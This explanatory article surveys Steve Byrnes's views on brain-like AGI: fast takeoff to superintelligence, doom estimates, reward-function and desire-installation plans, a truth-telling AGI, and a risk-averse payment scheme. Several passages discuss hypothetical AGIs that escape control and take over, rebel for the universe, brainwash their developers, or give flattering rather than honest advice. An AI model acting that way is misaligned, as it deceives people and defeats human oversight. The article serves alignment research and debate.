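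A reader replied that an LLM could work out a good explanation of matrices, write it down as a note to itself and build on it, and that RL could train it to write useful notes. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material. He said that as of March 2026 nobody had run the experiment. Even if he is right about how it would turn out, engineers could let an LLM update its weights as it works, and he leaves open whether that would succeed. Seth Herd, a colleague who commented on drafts of both *Foom & Doom* posts, expects LLMs with added continual learning to reach AGI first.

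Byrnes argues that the good behavior LLMs get from imitation would not make things safe. If LLMs keep relying on imitation, he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will build superintelligence another way. If engineers do get them past that limit, he expects them to do it by making the models much more consequentialist, which would remove the reason for their good behavior.

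### A sudden jump to superintelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train LLMs in 2022. He expects real teams to use perhaps ten data-center chips and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Once the new method produces anything that looks like a step toward AGI, he thinks superintelligence might need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research, which would take two years at most. The same training run might produce both that first step and superintelligence.

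He expects such a short gap because a brain-like AGI would have to work out human knowledge for itself rather than copy it, much as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He thinks anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from doing impressive work that LLMs can't already do. Once it could do such work, its makers could give it more neurons, run it faster and let copies share what they had learned.

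If this is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Developers might have no time to test weaker versions or use them to supervise stronger ones. Byrnes thinks a leading group that kept its algorithm secret could slow things down by months at best. He also expects that one AI could overpower all its rivals, because it would arrive in a world with many unguarded computers and unexploited opportunities.

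Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AIs safely even if they are untrustworthy, disagreed in a comment. He expects people to find inefficient versions of the algorithm first and run them on huge clusters. He thinks one of these systems would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation to get useful results sooner. Greenblatt added that computers took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. He estimated that even AlphaZero's method needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

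Byrnes replied that adding imitation might make the new method worse, because someone who automatically repeated what another person said would learn less than someone who asked what that person meant. Another reader argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm might consist of 20 separate innovations, each useful and each hard to find. Byrnes thinks many of the parts are essential, so a system missing some of them would not impress people who already have LLMs.

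Greenblatt's argument about computing power is harder to answer. The data centers already exist, and if an inefficient version works, someone can run it there. Byrnes's position depends on the gap between a version that barely works and one that works well being very small. Others can't easily check this because he is reluctant to publish details of how the cortex might work.

### Timing, odds and a pause

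Byrnes loosely guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away. He reminds people who find that too short that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and he tells people who find it too long that 2050 isn't far enough away to rule out. One reader asked why anyone should expect a better method within ten years if LLMs fail, since neuroscientists have already been looking for so long. A second reader answered that computing is now cheap enough to run many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime's thinking, at around $200,000 each. The second reader still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if present progress stalled.

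The often-repeated 90% figure for Byrnes's pessimism comes from an interviewer, Shapira, who introduces him in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* as having "a whopping 90% P(Doom)". P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Byrnes himself uses a figure of about 90% in *Steve Byrnes’s Shortform*, but for how much he agrees with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his own posts he is very pessimistic but less exact. He writes that brain-like AGI will "probably kill us all", and he belongs to a camp that finds a 50% chance of survival "deliriously over-optimistic". If AGI were 25 years away, he would think he was much more likely to die from it than from everything else combined.

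Byrnes would like AGI to come later, because work on alignment is nowhere near ready, but he doubts that campaigns for a pause will delay it much. Most of these campaigns focus on LLMs, whereas he thinks researchers who test small models and publish the results are doing the dangerous work. These researchers can tell campaigners that they don't like LLMs either, and Byrnes says nearly all of them already describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability". Governments can find a giant data center, but he thinks they are very unlikely to ban toy models and papers. He still considers outreach about the danger worthwhile, partly because it helps safety research.

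### His view of LLMs in late 2026

Byrnes now says that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that they cannot transform the world without those missing abilities. He used to say that they would "plateau", but in June 2026 he called that word a poor choice, since chess engines also keep improving and are not about to take over the world.

By the summer of 2026, LLMs had produced new results in mathematics, including one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. Byrnes compares learning such a result to being told a man's name, because mathematicians can quickly fit it into concepts they already have. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

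New mathematical results from LLMs fit poorly with Byrnes's comparison of LLMs to ordinary research aids such as Google and programming tools. They do not refute his narrower claim that LLMs will always be worse than people at inventing a fundamentally different kind of AI. He would also expect LLMs to do well at mathematics, because they can learn from plenty of human work and a computer can check many of the answers.

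Byrnes's example is an AI that builds a billion-dollar company unaided, and none is known to have done so. But this is a slow test, because even a model with the ability would need years to grow the company. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn his claim about LLMs' limits into concrete predictions, and few results short of extreme ones would prove the claim wrong. He is confident that LLMs will never invent science centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, and he leans toward thinking that they could not wipe out humanity.

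Byrnes says his estimate of when brain-like AGI will arrive more or less assumes business as usual. If LLMs turn out to speed up the research a lot, brain-like AGI may arrive toward the early end of his range or sooner, leaving less time to find a safe reward function.

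## His proposals for giving such an AGI good motives

Since at least 2022, Byrnes has had two ideas for giving a brain-like AGI good motives. In *My AGI safety research*, he writes that developers could intervene either on the AGI's desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law, or on the reward function from which its desires develop. He thinks both ideas have severe, possibly unsolvable problems, but he has no better ideas.

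### Installing a desire

Byrnes describes the direct method in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). The AGI first learns what "human flourishing" means by observing the world. Engineers then get it to think about human flourishing, and they record which parts of its network become active. Next, they adjust the critic, which judges how good each thought is, so that it gives this pattern of activity a high score. Plans that involve human flourishing should then appeal to the AGI.

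The plan aims for a future much better than the present, not the best possible one. Byrnes wrote that he had no strong reason to think it would or wouldn't work. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* gives a more hopeful assessment, describing it as one of two plans that are more specific and practical than the rest.

One worry is that the AGI might edit its own beliefs until it thought that hydrogen was human flourishing. Byrnes answers that it would judge this idea by its current values and reject it. If he loved the moon and a villain threatened to blow it up, he wouldn't train himself to believe that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon. A reader of *Plan for mediocre alignment* replied that people do such things all the time. For instance, someone may claim to value peace and harmony but really just avoid arguments, and refuse to listen when a friend points this out.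 Such people mostly had a poor idea of what they valued to begin with, so the example doesn't refute Byrnes's point about deliberate self-deception. But it does show another danger, that an AGI would protect a badly chosen concept as firmly as a good one.

Even a well-chosen concept can break down in unusual cases. In *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, Byrnes asks whether it is "helpful" to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god, which depends on exactly what the word means. A brain-like AGI never stops learning and would keep encountering technologies and ideas that did not exist when engineers installed its desires. It would have to extend its concepts to cover them, and Byrnes has no great ideas for ensuring it does this in ways people would endorse. This is his main worry about the plan. It also unnerves him that no creature has ever had a motivation system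 like this.

### A field of reward function design

Byrnes proposes working out how human social instincts function and writing a reward function inspired by them. He thinks this could work in principle because at least a few people turn out wise and kind. His biggest concern at the end of 2025 was that these instincts might only produce good behavior in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power, and that it might not be feasible to keep an AGI in those conditions for as long as it runs.

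He wants other researchers to help, and in 2025 he called for a field of reward function design. He complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always been more interested in how a system can maximize reward than in what it should be rewarded for. The exceptions he lists include curiosity drives, which reward a system for exploring what it doesn't yet understand, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behavior. He would like dozens more such ideas.

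In *Conclusion*, Byrnes rates this program four stars out of five, or five when it focuses on ideas relevant to alignment. He also gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none on what its reward function is. They can study learning without knowing the whole function, because they already know that a rat will work for cheese and avoid electric shocks. He gives minus five stars to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithm, which he would rather nobody did yet.

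### What sympathy and approval would do

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what would happen if an AGI had something like human social rewards. He would leave out the two rewards that make people enjoy hurting their enemies, perhaps by having the AGI treat everyone as a friend. It could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the human brain circuit behind these rewards works by briefly simulating what someone else feels, and this simulation might go wrong in an AGI that had no spite. He may therefore have to include a little spite, possibly only during training.

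The two remaining options are Sympathy Reward, which an AGI would get when other people feel pleasure, and Approval Reward, which it would get when they think well of it. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want as much pleasure in the world as possible, regardless of what people wanted for themselves. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure.

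Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. Byrnes says that in people it leads to pride, a self-image, and respect for social norms and what others want. He argued in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that this reward plays a large part in keeping people from seeking power ruthlessly. He thinks a useful AGI needs the same restraint. Suppose its developers ask it how to align a superintelligence. If it only wants them to like the answer now, it will write something persuasive, and experts already disagree about which alignment plans are any good. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take over and brainwash them. Byrnes therefore wants an AGI that is honest because it takes pride in honesty.

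### Three ways this could go wrong

The AGI might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human sympathy responds to innate cues such as faces and voices, but culture and convenience also affect it, and people often avoid thinking about suffering because it is unpleasant. Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning software to detect human faces and speech, and have the AGI care only about people. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to. Byrnes says people mostly do "when it's costless", but many of the ways people treat animals badly save money.

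Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether good behavior depends on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so this fear would not stop it. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it.

But people also try to live up to the standards of someone who will never judge them and can't be brainwashed, such as a cartoon character. Byrnes says he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people in public when he is sure he's right. He concludes that he mainly cares about being honest and correct, and that this kind of pride can survive a huge imbalance of power if it develops in the right way. A reader suggested that someone who disagrees in public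 may still expect others to eventually agree. Byrnes's evidence is mostly introspection, and he has never had unchecked power. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power, but admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute.

The AGI's long-term goals might also weaken its virtues. If it wanted a universe of hedonium but also wanted to respect social norms, it might gradually change the norms until they allowed hedonium. Byrnes replies that an AGI with foresight could notice this and object, whereas nobody controls how human culture drifts. He adds that very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. Sympathy might start to dominate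 as soon as it was strong enough to have any effect.

### How an AGI might come to value honesty

Byrnes describes two ways that Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think wine expertise is great, so he takes it up and feels proud of it. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine, so he admires people who know a lot about it, and Approval Reward makes him proud to be the sort of person he admires.

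Person-first pride seems risky in an AGI. Its developers could choose whose approval it wants, say Hugh's, but not how it tries to get that approval. Hugh might approve of some answers because they were honest and others because they were flattering, so the AGI would probably learn to please him. Byrnes thinks it would learn to come across as honest more easily than to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how it comes across.

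Byrnes prefers to start from a desire. If an AGI innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to admire people who think and explain clearly, and take pride in doing the same. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way. He also suspects that a person's excitement about a subject leads them to imagine other people being excited about it too. If that happens only because they wrongly assume that everyone shares their tastes, a smart AGI would soon correct the mistake and might lose the motive.

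The AGI might watch a lot of video of people and then talk with selected people, who would praise it when it solved a problem. It would also need concepts for human emotions that the reward function could detect. Byrnes leans toward letting the AGI learn these concepts by observation and having programmers find and label them, though nobody has a complete model of human emotions.

Byrnes admits that he may like the desire-first route because it resembles his own temperament. He also says nobody would invent such a convoluted scheme without the human example. This could mean that the scheme is fragile, or that a simpler principle lies behind it that researchers haven't found.

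### An AGI that tells people the truth

Byrnes tentatively favors what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website and might think a hundred times faster than he does. Its job would be to work out what to do about superintelligence and tell people, even if they didn't want to hear it. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but every other plan he can think of seems worse to him.

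One reader asked whether people who seek the truth are really after status, and how an AGI without that motive would decide what to think about. Byrnes answered that people sometimes defend a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. He wants the AGI to care about the future as well as enjoy figuring things out, so that it works on important questions. But if it cared too much about the future, it might escape and take charge. He thinks a balance is possible because some people seem to have found one.

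Byrnes judges any plan by whether engineers know how to give the AGI the intended motive, whether the plan would quickly protect the world from a rogue superintelligence, and whether people would agree to carry it out. Most good uses of AGI fail the second test. The first group to build AGI would have only months to make the world safe because other groups would be close behind, and an AGI that only cured cancer would not provide that protection.

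The truth-telling AGI is the proposal people would most easily agree on, since it only talks, and even people who dismiss the risk of extinction might be curious about its opinion. Byrnes has only a vague idea for the technical part, which is to start from a dislike of confusion. He thinks people would have to mostly solve technical alignment before building this AGI, so they could not leave that work to it.

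The proposal's greatest weakness is that people might not listen to the AGI. Byrnes suspects that stopping a rogue superintelligence will take something drastic and unpalatable. If the AGI reached the same conclusion, he doesn't expect people to believe it firmly enough to act. A record of success in forecasting or mathematics would make the AGI more credible. It might also be superhumanly persuasive, but then it could persuade people of falsehoods.

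An AGI that wanted to solve the problem itself would not have to persuade anyone. Byrnes is fairly confident that it could stop rogue AIs, but he expects it to escape human control and become a global dictator, hopefully a kind one that would later hand over power. It would have to stay good while inventing new technology and perhaps rewriting itself, and any flaw in its values could shape the whole future. He also thinks developers might agree to build "an AGI that wants a great future" without expecting it to take over. Their agreement would therefore be weak evidence that they would accept the outcome he expects.

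Byrnes calls corrigibility "strictly worse and harder" than his favorite proposal, a truth-telling AGI. Corrigibility aims for an AI that helps people with whatever they are already doing and lets them correct it. Most people aren't working to protect the world from superintelligence, so most of its help would go to other work. Its idea of helpfulness would also come from ordinary people, who don't consider it kind to keep arguing with someone who wants to drop the subject. An AGI that wanted to seem helpful would therefore tell people what they wanted to hear. But the truth-telling AGI would be no easier to correct if its developers got it wrong, and Byrnes admits that it could probably convince people of anything.

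### Whether to keep updating its values

Suppose an AGI gets feedback on what is honest and what isn't. If it keeps learning from the feedback, as it would with a reward function that keeps operating, it will eventually face situations, perhaps created by new technology, in which the feedback rewards something other than honesty. If the updates stop, as they would after a desire is installed once, its idea of honesty will become outdated as it learns more about the world. Byrnes now sees his two original plans as points on one spectrum, and he doesn't like any part of that spectrum.

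Developers face a related dilemma about whether to let the AGI's values change. If they don't fix any values, such as that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AGI will want after it has learned and invented a great deal. Fixing some values prevents moral progress and may make the AGI brittle. For a while, Byrnes kept rejecting plans because of one side of such a dilemma, then rejecting their replacements because of the other. He now points out that human societies face the same dilemmas.

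He leans toward letting the AGI keep updating, as people do, and trusting it to look ahead and protect the values it cares about. An AGI that only gave advice could also start helping before it had changed the world much. But he thinks enough philosophy might upset its concepts even if it never built anything. One reader proposed that the AGI predict where a change to its values would eventually lead, so it could reject one that would end in torture. The AGI would still need decent values at the start to recognize that outcome as bad.

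### Paying a cautious AI to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose a way to be safe even if an AI has bad goals. Developers would train it to prefer a small, likely payment to a less likely chance of enormous wealth, and then pay it not to rebel. One suitable way for it to value wealth is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is wealth in dollars, and u approaches 1 as wealth grows without limit. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, it will cooperate when:

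0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

An offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day, is enough. An AI that only wanted to maximize its expected wealth would need an offer of more than half the universe, even if it were sure of getting paid.

A commenter suggested this to Byrnes in July 2026 as an answer to his problem. Byrnes replied with an example in which a company asks its AI how to stop somebody else's rogue superintelligence. The AI has three choices:

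| Choice | Result for the AI |
|---|---|
| Rebel | 50%: rules the universe; 50%: gets nothing and the rogue AI crushes it |
| Give pleasing but useless advice | Gets $500, then the rogue AI crushes it |
| Give honest advice | X%: gets $500 and survives; otherwise gets nothing and the rogue AI crushes it |

If ruling the universe is worth 1 and getting nothing before the rogue AI wins is worth 0, rebellion is worth 0.5 on average. If getting $500 and surviving is worth G, honest advice is worth X × G. G can't be more than 1, so honest advice can beat rebellion only if it works more than half the time. With the formula above, G is about 0.993, so X would have to be above about 50.3%. Making the AI even more cautious cannot bring the threshold below 50%.

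Caution can also make giving bad advice more attractive to an AI. An AI that prefers a certain $500 to a chance at the universe may also prefer the $500 to the risk that people will reject its honest advice. Promising to pay the AI later, once everyone knows whether the advice was good, doesn't help if bad advice leaves nobody to pay it.

The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but thought X could be close to 100% if people let the AI carry out its plan without having to convince them. Byrnes answered that the AI could then leave. It would be a rogue AI itself, though it might well stop other rogue AIs to protect itself. In a final reply, the commenter proposed giving the AI control of the account that pays it. Its chance of getting paid would then be at least as high as its chance of winning a rebellion. With this type of caution, it also would not become bolder as it got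 richer.

This answers whether the AI would trust people to pay, but people would still depend on an AI with bad goals staying content with its wages when nobody could stop it. MacAskill and Thornley accept that their method won't hold back an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They want to use it on earlier, weaker AIs, which could help align the stronger ones. That makes sense if enough time passes between the weaker AIs and the stronger ones, but Byrnes doubts that it will.

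### Whether safe motives must resemble human ones

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions a different assumption, that safe AIs need human-like motives. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs with strange, inhuman drives will destroy humanity, but it also bears on Byrnes's plan to borrow human instincts. Carlsmith accepts that a powerful enough AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future. He therefore wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks their reasons for refusing could be quite unlike ours.

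He compares this to image-recognition software, which can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. An AI could likewise have an odd idea of obedience, as long as it behaved safely in the situations it actually met. Developers could also limit its opportunities to rebel, so its motives would not have to withstand every temptation. If asked to pursue a long-term goal, such an AI would do so because it was told to, much as a virtuous person might work hard to save children because virtue requires it.

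Byrnes would agree with Carlsmith that an AI needs motives about how it acts as well as what it achieves, but they differ over where to get those motives. Carlsmith is encouraged by how well current AIs apply good behavior to new situations, and notes that they learn human concepts such as honesty early, from human text. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to lack the habits that LLMs get from imitating people, so the behavior of LLMs would be little evidence of how it would behave. Carlsmith is also mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, a stage that Byrnes expects to be very short.

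Carlsmith admits that an AI told to pursue a goal within limits may find a harmful route that the limits don't cover. He also thinks strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new conditions. Byrnes makes a similar point when he argues for human templates, since people can at least use their own experience to guess how those might fail. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives in AIs smarter than people, though he thinks it is more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

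### The personality project

Byrnes's next step is to study why people differ, for example in whether they want to find the truth or say what their listeners want to hear, and in whether they respect other people's wishes. He believes much of this variation comes from genes that make the same innate drives stronger in some people than in others. He hopes to connect the large literature on personality with his theory of those drives, because an AGI's developers would have to choose how strong to make each one.

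One reader warned that Byrnes might find nothing, since little research links personality to genes or brain mechanisms. Byrnes published six more posts between the July notes and the end of August 2026, none about the personality project and most about LLMs and what AGI would be able to do.
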